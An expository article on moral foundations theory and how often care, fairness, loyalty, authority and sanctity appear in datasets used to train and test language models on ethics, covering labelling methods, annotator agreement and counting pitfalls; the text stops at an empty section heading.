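# Harm and Fairness versus Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity in AI Moral Datasets

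## Moral foundations theory and how it is used to sort moral text

A moral dataset is a collection of situations, rules or judgements that researchers use to train or test a language model on right and wrong. One item might describe a woman who kicks her neighbour's dog, and another a man, alone at home, who tears pages out of an old holy book to line his rabbit hutch. Many people would condemn both acts, though only the first causes suffering. Moral datasets are reputed to contain many cases like the kicked dog and few like the torn book.

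Such an imbalance could have several causes. The people who write and label the items may care more about cruelty than about sacrilege. The websites that supply the situations may contain many quarrels between flatmates but few acts of desecration. Or the designers may have decided that acts without a victim don't belong in a moral dataset. Choosing between these explanations requires counting the items in each moral category. The categories usually come from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that moral judgement rests on several distinct kinds of intuition.

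### Where the theory came from

Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, describe the theory's history as a gradual widening of what psychologists considered moral. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded modern moral psychology in the late 1960s, held that morality comes down to justice. In his scheme, a child who valued authority or group loyalty was only halfway through moral development. Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that an ethic of care does not derive from justice, and Kohlberg eventually agreed. In 1983, Elliot Turiel defined the moral domain as matters of justice, rights and welfare, as distinct from convention, taste or prudence.

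The anthropologist Richard Shweder thought psychologists had studied only the part of morality that secular Western societies have developed most. Drawing on research in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar, he proposed that people around the world moralize in terms of one or more of three ethics: autonomy, which concerns harm, rights and justice; community, which concerns duty, respect and loyalty; and divinity, which concerns purity, sanctity and sin. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who had worked with Shweder, acknowledges on his website that moral foundations theory draws heavily on this scheme.

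In 2004 Haidt and Craig Joseph, who studied how ideas of virtue differ between cultures, looked for concerns that appear in moral codes around the world and already had an evolutionary explanation. They compared these concerns to taste receptors, because cuisines vary widely but all have to taste good to people with the same few kinds of receptor. They settled on five candidates, and Jesse Graham later worked with Haidt and others on ways to measure them.

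In moral foundations theory, a foundation is an innate readiness to learn a certain kind of moral concern, which upbringing then shapes. Graham and colleagues give the example of a girl in a traditional Hindu household who bows to elders and guests throughout childhood and develops an automatic sense of rank. A girl in a secular American household may never develop one, although she started with the same readiness. The theorists call their project descriptive, meaning that they do not try to determine what is right, and they expected their list of foundations to change. Other psychologists doubt that these are the right categories.

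### The five foundations

Care is about suffering. Graham and colleagues trace it to the long dependence of human children, though baby seals and cartoon characters now trigger it too. Kicking a dog violates it. Fairness is about cheating and cooperation between partners in an exchange. A flatmate who eats from the shared fridge but never buys any food violates it, and people can even feel cheated by a vending machine that swallows their coins. Loyalty is about standing by one's own group, such as a team or a nation, and a player who sells the team's tactics to a rival violates it. Authority is about deference to legitimate rank and to tradition. A typical violation is a pupil swearing at the headteacher in assembly.

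Sanctity may need more explaining to a secular reader. It covers contamination, both of the body and of the spirit. Its characteristic emotion is disgust, which many researchers think evolved to keep people away from disease, and its virtues include chastity, piety and cleanliness. The torn holy book falls under it. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, cite another case from Shweder's research in India: among Brahmins, a son does wrong if he eats meat or cuts his hair in the ten days after his father's death, because death brings a kind of pollution. Most people in Western countries would see nothing there to judge. (WEIRD is psychologists' shorthand for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies.)

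Older texts call the five harm, reciprocity, ingroup, respect and purity, and some recent ones still say purity.

Moral foundations theorists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity the binding foundations because they hold groups together. Critics of moral datasets complain that the individualizing foundations crowd out the binding ones, which are just as important in many of the world's moralities. The grouping fits some populations better than others. Atari and colleagues report that the individualizing and binding foundations form two separate clusters in American survey answers, while all five are more densely connected in Iranian answers. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009) reports that, within the United States, liberals favour the individualizing foundations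 and conservatives use all five more equally.

Haidt proposed liberty as a sixth foundation in 2012. *Understanding Libertarian Morality* (Iyer, Koleva and colleagues, 2012) reports that libertarians kept objecting that the researchers' questions missed their core value. The team wrote eleven new questions and put them to 3,732 people. The answers fell into two clusters, one about economic freedom (keeping what one earns, without government interference) and one about living as one likes so long as others can do the same. By 2012, researchers had already built word lists and labelled texts around the other five foundations. *LML* (2024), which presents a word list for liberty, notes that liberty at first had no such resources. Many counts therefore leave it out.

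### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), the standard survey, measures people rather than texts. It has 32 questions, two of which only catch inattentive respondents (one is about whether being good at maths bears on right and wrong). In the first half, respondents rate how relevant certain considerations are to their moral judgements, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, betrayed their group or did something disgusting. The scale runs from 0 for "not at all" to 5 for "extremely". In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements, such as that chastity is an important virtue, again from 0 to 5.

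Each foundation's score is the sum of the answers to six questions and runs from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for sanctity. Other researchers average the answers instead. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition*, for example, uses a scale from 1 to 6, averages the six answers for each foundation, and then averages the foundations into one individualizing score (4.60 in its sample) and one binding score (3.28). The 2023 revision by Atari and colleagues splits fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (reward in line with merit).

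These scores measure how much weight a person gives a foundation when it comes up. They do not measure how often it comes up, so a low sanctity score does not predict how many sanctity cases a dataset will contain.

### Three ways to tag a text

To count moral foundations in text, researchers can label it by hand, with a word list, or with a trained classifier.

Hand labelling relies on annotators, people a research team pays or trains to write or label items. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then kept the five best to finish labelling 16,123 Reddit comments. At least three annotators read each comment and marked every foundation as present or absent, so one comment could have several labels or none.

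When annotators disagree, researchers need a rule for combining their labels. Trager and colleagues count a foundation as present if at least half the annotators marked it. *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used a somewhat larger version of the same corpus and counted a foundation if even one annotator marked it. The choice of rule considerably affects how common care appears relative to sanctity. If one annotator is enough, care appears in 26.5% of comments and sanctity in 9.8%, a ratio of less than three to one. If at least half must agree, the figures drop to about 12.6% and 2.0%, and the ratio rises above six to one.

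Sorting text with a word list takes much less work. A program looks up each word in a text and adds a point to whichever foundation the list assigns; "deceive", for example, might add a point to loyalty. Anyone can see why a text got its score. But the program ignores context, and the lists differ greatly. Nguyen and colleagues compared three widely used lists, of roughly 600, 2,000 and 3,200 words, and found that nearly nine in ten words in the largest appear in neither of the others. One list puts "father" under authority and "mother" under care. In one 140-word post, the single word "refuse" was enough to produce a score for authority.

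A trained classifier is a program that learns from human-labelled texts and then labels new ones. Nguyen and colleagues built one, Mformer, by training a language model on 87,135 tweets, news sentences and Reddit comments. On a standard measure of how well a classifier separates texts that express a foundation from texts that don't, Mformer beat earlier tools by 4 to 12% on familiar kinds of text and by up to 17% on unfamiliar ones. Classifiers can still perform poorly on kinds of text they weren't trained on. When Trager and colleagues trained one on Reddit comments and tested it on tweets, it found 48% of the tweets that humans had labelled as care but only 18% of those labelled as sanctity. The share of flagged tweets that were false alarms was similar for both foundations. Counts from that classifier would therefore make sanctity look rarer, relative to care, than it was in the human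 labels.

In practice, researchers combine word lists with human labelling. *The Moralization Corpus* (2025) used a dictionary of moral words to find passages and then had people label them. Trager and colleagues also used a list of seed words to over-sample morally charged comments, since most of what people post on Reddit has no moral content. So even in a hand-labelled corpus, a word list may have partly determined which texts were included.

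### Share of items and share of labels

Once the labels are in place, there are two ways to report them, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion. Take ten invented items:

| Item | Labels |
|---|---|
| A boy shoves his sister off a swing to take her turn | care, fairness |
| A landlord invents damage to keep a poor tenant's deposit | care, fairness |
| A soldier deserts his unit and leaves the wounded behind | care, loyalty, authority |
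| A manager blames a junior colleague for her own mistake | care, fairness |
| A pupil humiliates a teacher in front of the class | care, authority |
| A player sells the team's tactics to a rival | fairness, loyalty |
| A daughter refuses to visit her dying father | care, loyalty, authority |
| A man lines a rabbit hutch with pages from a holy book | sanctity |
| A woman tells a friend's painful secret to get a laugh | care, loyalty |
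| A driver jumps the queue for a ferry | fairness |

Another annotator might well label some of these differently. As they stand, the ten items carry 20 labels.

| Foundation | Items that carry it | Share of items | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 7 | 70% | 35% |
| Fairness | 5 | 50% | 25% |
| Loyalty | 4 | 40% | 20% |
| Authority | 3 | 30% | 15% |
| Sanctity | 1 | 10% | 5% |

A foundation's share of items is the percentage of items labeled with it. These shares add up to 200% here because the average item has two labels. A foundation's share of labels is its percentage of all foundation labels, and these shares always add up to 100%. Dividing the share of items by the average number of labels per item gives the share of labels. For care, 70% divided by 2 is 35%.

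With five foundations, an even split gives each one 20% of the labels. In the example, loyalty makes up exactly 20% of the labels, although it appears in 40% of the items. Comparing that 40% with the 20% benchmark would wrongly suggest that loyalty has twice its even share.

In the Twitter data that Nguyen and colleagues used, 40.6% of tweets carry the care label. Tweets can carry more than one label, and the percentages for the five foundations sum to 163.3%, so care makes up about 25% of labels. Both figures are correct, but the 40.6% makes care look more dominant.

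The share of items also depends on whether items with no moral content are counted. More than six in ten comments in the Reddit corpus are non-moral by majority vote, so dividing by all comments instead of only the moral ones makes every foundation look scarce. The share of labels avoids this problem because an item without labels adds nothing to the numerator or the denominator.

### Annotated corpora and ethics datasets

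Most of the collections so far are annotated text corpora, in which researchers labelled text that people had already written for their own reasons. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) lists more than a dozen collections with foundation labels. For one of them, annotators hand-labelled 35,108 tweets on topics such as Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy. *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (Cao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) contains 25,671 hand-labelled comments from the Chinese platform Weibo. Researchers use such corpora to study moral language and to train classifiers.

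The survey also lists the Moral Integrity Corpus, which has a different purpose. It contains 38,000 pairs of prompts and replies with moral annotations and grew out of Social Chemistry 101, a large collection of norms about everyday situations. The basic unit in both is the rule of thumb, a one-sentence norm written by an annotator, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". Researchers use collections like these to teach a language model ethics or to test what it has learned.

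A loyalty label on a tweet therefore records that the writer appealed to loyalty or complained of betrayal, perhaps in a way that most readers would reject, while the same label on a rule of thumb marks a norm that a model may learn to follow. If sanctity is rare in a corpus of tweets about elections and hurricanes, the choice of topics may explain it. If it is rare among rules of thumb, a model that learns from them will have few examples of that kind of judgement, and the argument over moral datasets is about this shortage. The tweets and comments still matter to that argument, because a classifier that sorts rules of thumb may well have learned its categories from such text.

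## How often each foundation appears in the datasets

The published figures support the complaint about moral datasets most clearly for sanctity. It is scarce in both of the large collections whose makers comment on its frequency. The evidence for loyalty and authority is patchier, and in one collection care seems no more common than either of them. Three of the best-known collections don't sort their items by foundation.

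### Social-Chem-101

Social-Chem-101, the dataset presented in *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), introduced the rule of thumb. Its 104,000 one-sentence situations come from four sources. Two are Reddit forums, one where people confess things (32,000 post titles) and one where they ask strangers whether they behaved badly (30,000). Another 30,000 are sentences from a corpus of short stories about everyday life, and the last 12,000 are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. Much of this material is domestic. One person has banned an ex from a Spotify account, another doesn't want to spend time with a sick girlfriend, and a family of six is trying not to be a burden on its weekend hosts.

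Annotators wrote one to five rules for each situation, explaining the basics of good and bad behaviour as they might to a five-year-old. They wrote 292,000 rules in total, averaging ten words each. In a separate step, annotators labelled each rule with its moral foundations, among other attributes. They had a one-line definition and an example for each of the five foundations, and could tick any number of them or none.

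The definitions of Loyalty and Sanctity probably affect the counts. Loyalty covers "obligations or concerns for group, family, and nation", and so many situations involve relatives and partners that an annotator could reasonably tick it very often. Sanctity covers disgust and purity, and its example is about peeing in a crowded public pool. Neither the definition nor the example mentions anything sacred, so an annotator might well hesitate to tick Sanctity for a rule about the torn holy book.

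Forbes and colleagues present the number of labels for each foundation in a chart, while their written analysis covers other labels, such as how many people would agree with a rule. Comparing loyalty with fairness therefore requires reading the chart or counting the released labels. Loyalty is defined so broadly that fairness may not be more common. Until someone reports the numbers, the usual claim that all three binding foundations appear less often than both individualizing ones is unproven for this dataset.

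Nguyen and colleagues give two totals for 29,239 rules, a tenth of the dataset. About 21% of these rules have no foundation label and a little over 60% have exactly one, which leaves fewer than 20% with two or more. The average rule therefore has between one and one and a half labels. If the five foundations were equally common, each would appear on roughly 20% to 30% of the rules. A loyalty share of 25% would then be about average, even though it might look high next to a low figure for sanctity.

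A recount also has to choose between counting rules and counting sets of labels. Forbes and colleagues collected 365,000 sets of labels for the 292,000 rules, because they had some rules labelled several times to see how much annotators differed. Counting sets of labels gives those rules extra weight.

Some situations produced few rules or none. Forbes and colleagues used keywords to remove the worst of the hateful and disturbing posts from the confessions forum. Annotators could also skip a situation if they had marked it as disturbing (because it involved torture or abuse, for instance) or as containing adult content. Skipping these situations removes serious cases of harm, as well as sexual conduct, which many traditions treat as a matter of sanctity. The example of care that annotators saw was mild: it's mean to tell someone they are less attractive than somebody else. So a large number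 of care labels wouldn't mean that the dataset covers cruelty well.

### The Moral Integrity Corpus

In *The Moral Integrity Corpus*, Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) applied the rule of thumb to conversations with chatbots. They began with nearly five million questions from the forum r/AskReddit and kept a question only if both it and its top answer contained a word from a moral foundations word list, along with a strongly subjective word. They put the remaining 217,700 questions to three chatbots of the time. They then dropped replies that contained no word from the list, and used a classifier to remove replies that were irrelevant or had no moral content.

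Ziems and colleagues drew 38,000 exchanges at random from what remained. Three annotators each wrote one rule for every exchange and marked the rule's foundations, producing 114,000 rules, 99,000 of them distinct. In one exchange, the chatbot is asked whether it ever smokes marijuana illegally, and it replies that it does, to relax. One rule for this exchange says that using harmful substances is bad, which they class under care. Another says that breaking the law is wrong, classed under authority, and a third says that trying recreational drugs is okay, classed under liberty.

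The Moral Integrity Corpus includes liberty as a sixth foundation, so an even split would give each foundation 16.7% of the labels instead of 20%. Liberty may also draw labels away from the other five. Nguyen and colleagues note that it can overlap with fairness and authority, so annotators without a liberty option might have chosen one of those. A fairness share from this corpus therefore isn't directly comparable with one from Social-Chem-101.

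Ziems and colleagues also put the foundation shares in a chart, so the comparison between loyalty and fairness is open here too. They do describe sanctity as "in the minority", in a passage about how well classifiers could recognize each foundation. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both misses and false alarms, their better classifier scored as follows:

| Foundation | Classifier's score |
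|---|---|
| Care | 75.3 |
| Loyalty | 62.7 |
| Fairness | 59.6 |
| Liberty | 58.0 |
| Authority | 54.3 |
| Sanctity | 40.8 |

Classifiers tend to do better when they have more examples to learn from, but a foundation can also score well because its vocabulary is distinctive. A rule that contains the word "betray" is easy to recognize as loyalty, even if such rules are rare. The scores fit the remark about sanctity, but they can't establish how the other foundations rank by frequency, including whether loyalty is more common than fairness.

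Ziems and colleagues argue that their data are representative with respect to moral foundations theory, citing the marijuana exchange, where care, liberty and authority all come up. That example shows that one question can raise several kinds of concern, but it is little evidence of how often each foundation appears in the data, and three of the six foundations don't appear in it.

### DailyDilemmas

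In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) used the language model GPT-4, rather than human annotators, to write the items. They gave it short actions from Social-Chem-101 on which people were likely to disagree at least somewhat, and had it turn each one into a dilemma with two possible choices. For example, GPT-4 turned "eating food you don't like" into a story about a dinner guest whose friend has gone to great trouble over a dish the guest can't stand. The guest can eat it or admit to disliking it.

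GPT-4 then described what might go wrong after each choice, listed everyone affected, and named the values at stake for each. If the guest eats the dish and falls ill, the values include the guest's self-sacrifice, the friend's care in cooking, and the professionalism of whoever treats the guest. Chiu and colleagues generated more than 50,000 dilemmas this way and discarded any value that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, which left 301 values. They sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics and took 80 from each, for a final set of 1,360.

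Chiu and colleagues also mapped the values onto the five foundations. Fairness was highest at 35%, sanctity was notably low, and care, loyalty and authority were fairly even. The paper describes the 35% as a proportion of dilemmas, but the accompanying chart shows values. If it is a share of value labels, the other four foundations divide the remaining 65%, and care, loyalty and authority must average between 16% and 22%. Only fairness would then be clearly above an even 20% share, and only sanctity clearly below it, so the complaint that harm crowds out loyalty and authority would not hold for this dataset.

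The low figure for sanctity is striking because Chiu and colleagues define the foundation loosely, as discipline, self-improvement, naturalness and spirituality. Ordinary values such as "discipline", which GPT-4 named 784 times in the full pool, could qualify without involving pollution or sacrilege. Religion and tradition is also one of the 17 topics, with 80 dilemmas, or about 6% of the set. But a dilemma about religion doesn't have to raise a question of sanctity. In the sample dilemma for that topic, one parent wants to take the children to church every Sunday and the other wants to let them decide when they are older. The conflict could as easily be about liberty or respect between spouses.

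The discarded values may matter too. Suppose GPT-4 had mentioned chastity in 90 dilemmas, fasting in 60 and ritual cleanliness in 40. Chiu and colleagues would have dropped all three before mapping any values to foundations, although their combined count would have passed the threshold. Such a filter is more likely to remove a concern that people express in many specific ways than one with a single common name, like fairness.

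Later users found fewer cases for some foundations in DailyDilemmas than these proportions suggest. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) needed dilemmas for each foundation to compare models' advice with the models' answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. They took care, fairness and loyalty cases from DailyDilemmas but reported that it had too few for authority and sanctity.

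The shortage of authority cases is hard to reconcile with the fairly even distribution that Chiu and colleagues describe. The results probably differ because the two teams counted different things. Chiu and colleagues had GPT-4 list values for everyone affected by a choice, including bystanders, so authority can be listed even when the dilemma is about something else. Jung and colleagues needed dilemmas in which one choice upholds authority and the other defies it. Their stricter standard seems more relevant to teaching or testing a model's judgement about authority.

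### ETHICS, Scruples and the Commonsense Norm Bank

Three other collections prominent in work on model ethics are organized around something other than moral foundations. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of 45 datasets by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, describes all three. By the survey's count, nine datasets rely on an ethical theory without explaining it even minimally, and another eight don't specify any theoretical basis.

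ETHICS consists of short scenarios in five parts: utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duty), virtue ethics, justice and commonsense morality. Online workers in North America and Great Britain wrote the scenarios, and the commonsense morality part also includes posts from Reddit. Justice corresponds closely to fairness, and utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effect on well-being, overlaps with care. Loyalty, authority and sanctity have no part of their own.

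Loyalty, authority and sanctity may still appear in the scenarios. A soldier's duty to obey could appear under deontology, and loyalty and piety are traditional virtues. But whether these foundations appear depends on what the workers happened to think of, and the names of the dataset's parts are a poor guide to that. Clausen and colleagues looked at sample items and found that many resembled everyday reasoning, personal preference or etiquette more than applications of an ethical theory. Someone would have to label the individual scenarios to find out how often each foundation appears.

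Scruples contains 32,000 real-life anecdotes from Reddit, each with the community's verdict on who was in the wrong. A second part pairs actions at random and records which action annotators preferred. Neither label includes a reason. For example, if a man skips his sister's wedding to watch a football final, Reddit users might judge him to be in the wrong because he hurt her feelings, broke a promise or failed in his duty to his family, and the verdict would be the same in each case.

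Scruples draws on r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. Nguyen and colleagues describe the forum's posts as being about non-violent conflicts the writer has recently had, which excludes the worst kinds of harm. Victimless wrongs are also unlikely to appear, because a man who tears up a holy book in private has had no conflict with anybody and has little reason to post.

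According to Ziems and colleagues, the Commonsense Norm Bank combines five datasets: Social-Chem-101, ETHICS, Scruples, Moral Stories (a set of short narratives) and the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Its makers used it to train Delphi, which responds to a described action with a verdict such as "it is bad". The Social Bias Inference Corpus, which includes Twitter posts, covers the prejudice implied by remarks. Prejudice against a group is mainly a matter of care and fairness, so including this corpus probably shifts the Norm Bank further towards the individualizing foundations. None of the five datasets specializes in religious, military or civic duties, which might have had the opposite effect.

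### Collections with planned proportions

The proportions are very different where researchers chose them in advance. The Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Clifford and colleagues published in 2015 to study people, now also serve as test items for language models. Each of the 132 vignettes is a single sentence about something the reader sees happen, such as a woman refusing to stand when a judge enters the courtroom. Clifford and colleagues wrote every vignette to violate only one foundation and showed it to about 30 people. They kept it if at least 60% chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% chose any other.

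The set has 99 vignettes, excluding those about liberty and those about merely odd behaviour. Care has 32, half about people and half about animals, and the other four foundations have 16 or 17 each. The three binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) together make up about half of the set, less than the 60% they would have if the vignettes were split evenly among the five foundations.

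To fill the gaps they had found, Jung and colleagues searched two Reddit advice forums for the 50 posts closest in meaning to each of the questionnaire's statements on authority and sanctity. A language model rewrote those posts as dilemmas, and one of the researchers removed the unsuitable ones. The final set has 227 dilemmas, of which 60 are about authority, 44 about sanctity, 43 each about fairness and loyalty, and 37 about care. The binding foundations (loyalty, authority and sanctity) account for 65% of the set.

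So a search of English-language advice forums does find some sanctity cases, but they may cover a narrow range. Jung and colleagues' example of sanctity is about whether to confront a family friend who refuses to shower. That is a question of hygiene, which is very different from the case of the Brahmin son who must not cut his hair after his father's death.

The table shows the figures that the makers and users of these datasets report. Each item in the last two rows has only one foundation label, so the share of items and the share of labels are the same.

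| Collection | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social-Chem-101 | In a chart | In a chart | In a chart | In a chart | In a chart |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | In a chart | In a chart | In a chart | In a chart | "In the minority" |
| DailyDilemmas | Close to loyalty and authority | 35% | Close to care and authority | Close to care and loyalty; too few usable cases | Lowest; too few usable cases |
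| ETHICS | No label | No label | No label | No label | No label |
| Scruples | No label | No label | No label | No label | No label |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | No label | No label | No label | No label | No label |
| Moral Foundations Vignettes | 32% | 16–17% | 16–17% | 16–17% | 16–17% |
| Dilemmas of Jung and colleagues | 16% | 19% | 19% | 26% | 19% |

### Counting every dataset the same way

These rows are hard to compare because the datasets were labeled in different ways. Annotators had five foundations to tick in Social-Chem-101 and six in the Moral Integrity Corpus. In DailyDilemmas, a language model named values, which the researchers then mapped to foundations. A difference between two datasets could therefore come from their content or from the method. Running one classifier over all of them would at least hold the method constant, and would also produce figures for the three collections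 that have no foundation labels.

Nguyen and colleagues came close to doing this. They ran their classifier, Mformer, on 29,239 rules from Social-Chem-101 and 11,375 from the Moral Integrity Corpus, as well as on the vignettes. But they wanted to know how well Mformer reproduced the existing labels, so they report its accuracy and not how often it found each foundation. They did not test it on ETHICS, Scruples or the Commonsense Norm Bank. The survey by Clausen and colleagues covers those three datasets but leaves out the sorting of text by foundation.

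Without a count that uses the same method for every dataset, it isn't possible to say reliably whether ETHICS contains less about sanctity than Social-Chem-101 does, or whether newer datasets are more skewed toward harm and fairness than older ones. Averaging the published figures wouldn't help, since they measure different things. The general claim that moral datasets neglect the binding foundations therefore rests on partial numbers from a handful of datasets.

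Mformer gives each text a score for each foundation, so an audit that used it would have to decide how high a score must be before the foundation counts as present. In a study of about 95,000 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, Nguyen and colleagues counted a foundation as present in the 20% of posts that scored highest for it. This gives every foundation the same overall share, so it can show where each foundation is concentrated but not whether one is rarer than another. For instance, they found more loyalty in posts about family than in other posts on the forum, but this doesn't mean that family posts contain more loyalty than care.

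A fixed cut-off avoids this problem. Nguyen and colleagues consider a score of 0.5 reasonable, because Mformer's scores roughly match the chance that a text carries the label. The match is best for care and fairness and looser at high scores for authority and sanctity. Mformer also performed worse on rules of thumb than on the kinds of text it learned from. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.83 to 0.85 on familiar text, but 0.70 to 0.80 on the rules of thumb in Social-Chem-101 and 0.65 to 0.75 on those in the Moral Integrity Corpus. Errors in those datasets' labels may explain part of the drop.

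Labelling a random sample by hand might be simpler and more convincing. If the same trained annotators labelled 400 items from each dataset, using the same definitions, and found sanctity in 5% of one dataset's items, the true share would probably lie between 3% and 7%, leaving aside annotator mistakes. That is precise enough to distinguish it from a dataset where sanctity appears in 15% of items. Covering the six large collections in the table would mean labelling 2,400 items, a small fraction of the labelling that went into Social-Chem-101.

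## Whether the counts measure what they claim to

Counting foundations by hand only works if annotators agree on which foundation a rule belongs to, and in the Moral Integrity Corpus they often didn't. Such disagreement, and the way each team defined its categories, could create an imbalance that isn't in the text or hide one that is. Both probably matter a lot for how fairness, loyalty and authority rank against each other, but much less for the finding that sanctity is rare.

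### How well annotators agree

Ziems and colleagues had new annotators relabel the rules in the Moral Integrity Corpus, three per rule, without seeing the conversations behind them. They report human performance on each foundation as an F1 score out of 100: 57.3 for care, 48.2 for loyalty, 37.8 for authority, 35.1 for fairness, 32.1 for liberty and 30.8 for sanctity. They don't explain how they calculated these scores, but presumably they compared the new labels with the original ones.

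F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For sanctity, precision is the share of an annotator's sanctity labels that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of the reference sanctity labels that the annotator found. If two people each labelled 100 rules as sanctity, an F1 of 30.8 would mean they agreed on only about 31. For care, they would have agreed on about 57.

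Annotators agreed less about fairness than about loyalty or authority, so these scores don't fit the idea that harm and unfairness are easier to recognize than the binding foundations.

A count with a low F1 score can be too high or too low, because misses reduce the count while false alarms increase it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 rules are about care and 50 are about sanctity. An annotator catches 60% of each kind and wrongly adds each label to 5% of the rules it doesn't fit. The annotator then labels 270 rules as care (240 correctly, 30 wrongly) and about 78 as sanctity (30 correctly, 48 wrongly). Care is eight times as common as sanctity in the rules, but only about three and a half times as common in the counts. The F1 scores are 72 for care and 47 for sanctity, although the annotator's error rates were the same for both.

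Random mistakes tend to make a rare foundation look more common than it is, so the true imbalance may be larger than the published one. Mistakes that consistently favor one foundation can do the opposite. If undecided annotators usually choose care, for example, care will be overcounted. The F1 scores alone can't show which kind of mistake is more common.

A classifier trained on the corpus scored higher than the human annotators on all six foundations, which Ziems and colleagues take as a sign that their categories are internally consistent. The result suggests that the labels follow a pattern, but the pattern could just be a convention the annotators had learned, such as labelling every rule about lying as loyalty. A classifier would learn that convention whether or not the convention made sense.

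Nguyen and colleagues suspect that both the Moral Integrity Corpus and Social-Chem-101 contain many wrong labels. In Social-Chem-101, the rule that people should temper honesty with compassion has no care label. In the Moral Integrity Corpus, the rule that it's wrong to fight in an unjust war has no fairness label. Both errors omit an individualizing foundation, but two examples, picked because a classifier disagreed with the labels, don't show whether most errors do the same.

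Forbes and colleagues don't discuss how well annotators agreed on each foundation in Social-Chem-101, but they had 50 people annotate each of 400 rules to see how answers varied with the annotators' backgrounds. If those annotations include the foundations, they would be well suited to measuring agreement.

### How definitions move cases

Annotators for the Moral Integrity Corpus had to pass a seven-question test, with six questions about moral foundations, and could get at most one wrong. The correct answer was loyalty for "Lying is wrong" and authority for a rule against sharing medical information without permission. Someone new to moral foundations theory might well have chosen fairness for the first and care for the second.

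Ziems and colleagues considered adding categories that other psychologists have proposed, including honesty and ownership, but decided against it, partly because they hadn't seen these concerns in an early look at their data. Rules about lying and stealing therefore had to go under other categories. The instructions put stealing under fairness, and one worked example labels the rule that it's unhelpful to make up facts as betrayal, the opposite of loyalty. A high loyalty count in this corpus could partly reflect rules about honesty, which many people wouldn't consider a group-minded concern.

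A rule against drugs can easily be classed as either care or sanctity. Ziems and colleagues class the rule against harmful substances, from the marijuana exchange, as care, but their instructions to annotators give "You shouldn't do drugs" as an example of sanctity. An annotator could choose either label and be right by the paper's own standards.

The other examples of sanctity in those instructions are rules against inappropriate jokes and against leaving dog mess at someone's door. Like the public pool example in Social-Chem-101, these broaden sanctity well beyond religion, which should make it more common. Sanctity is still scarce in the Moral Integrity Corpus, which suggests that the shortage is real and that rules about sacred things are even rarer.

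The counts for loyalty and authority depend much more on where the boundaries between categories are. Take the rule "You shouldn't neglect a sick parent." It fits care, because the parent suffers. It also fits loyalty, since Social-Chem-101 includes obligations to family in its definition, and the Moral Integrity Corpus gives "You should be there for your family" as an example. And it fits authority, which includes deference to tradition in Social-Chem-101, and social roles and duties in the Moral Integrity Corpus. In a society where caring for one's parents is the central duty of a grown child, people might think of authority first.

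Suppose that 100 of 1,000 rules are about sick or elderly parents, and the other 900 have one label each: 300 care, 250 fairness, 150 loyalty, 150 authority and 50 sanctity. The shares of labels then depend on what annotators do with those 100 rules:

| Label for the 100 rules | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Binding foundations together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 40% | 25% | 15% | 15% | 5% | 35% |
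| Loyalty | 30% | 25% | 25% | 15% | 5% | 45% |
| Authority | 30% | 25% | 15% | 25% | 5% | 45% |
| All three | 33% | 21% | 21% | 21% | 4% | 46% |

If annotators choose care, the individualizing foundations lead by 65% to 35%. If they choose loyalty, their lead shrinks to 55% to 45% and loyalty becomes as common as fairness, while sanctity's share barely changes. Family situations are so common in Social-Chem-101 that choices like this could easily determine whether loyalty looks neglected.

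The wording of a rule also affects its label. In Social-Chem-101, one person wrote each rule and usually a different person labelled it. The labeller would probably choose care for "It's cruel to leave your sick mother alone" but loyalty for "You should stand by your family", even if both rules were written about the same situation.

### A word list and a classifier on the same stories

Automatic methods apply the same procedure to every text, but they can still disagree with each other. An earlier study used a list of about 2,000 words to find the foundations in more than 100,000 discussions from r/AmItheAsshole. Nguyen and colleagues show the disagreement by repeating the analysis with their classifier, Mformer.

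In posts about both family and marriage, the word list made every foundation except fairness look prominent, while with Mformer only loyalty stood out. In the verdicts other users gave on these posts, both methods showed care to be important, but the word list also showed sanctity, while Mformer showed loyalty. The two methods gave different results for most of the 47 topics in the earlier study.

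The length of the posts may explain part of this. Nguyen and colleagues found that longer texts share more words with the list (a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match). A long account of a marital quarrel is bound to contain a few listed words for almost any foundation. Dividing the number of matches by the text's word count largely removes this effect, so researchers who use word lists should at least do that.

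Mformer is probably closer to the truth, because it reproduces human labels better on every kind of text that Nguyen and colleagues tested, apart from one foundation in one dataset. But its categories come from the annotators whose labels it was trained on, so it isn't neutral. And because its cut-off gives every foundation the same overall share, it can't be used to determine whether loyalty is more common than care on the forum.

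Word lists often did only slightly better than chance at picking out which of the short rules in Social-Chem-101 had a given label. Using a word list to count the foundations in that dataset would produce numbers with very little connection to the annotators' labels.

### Whether the two groups hold together

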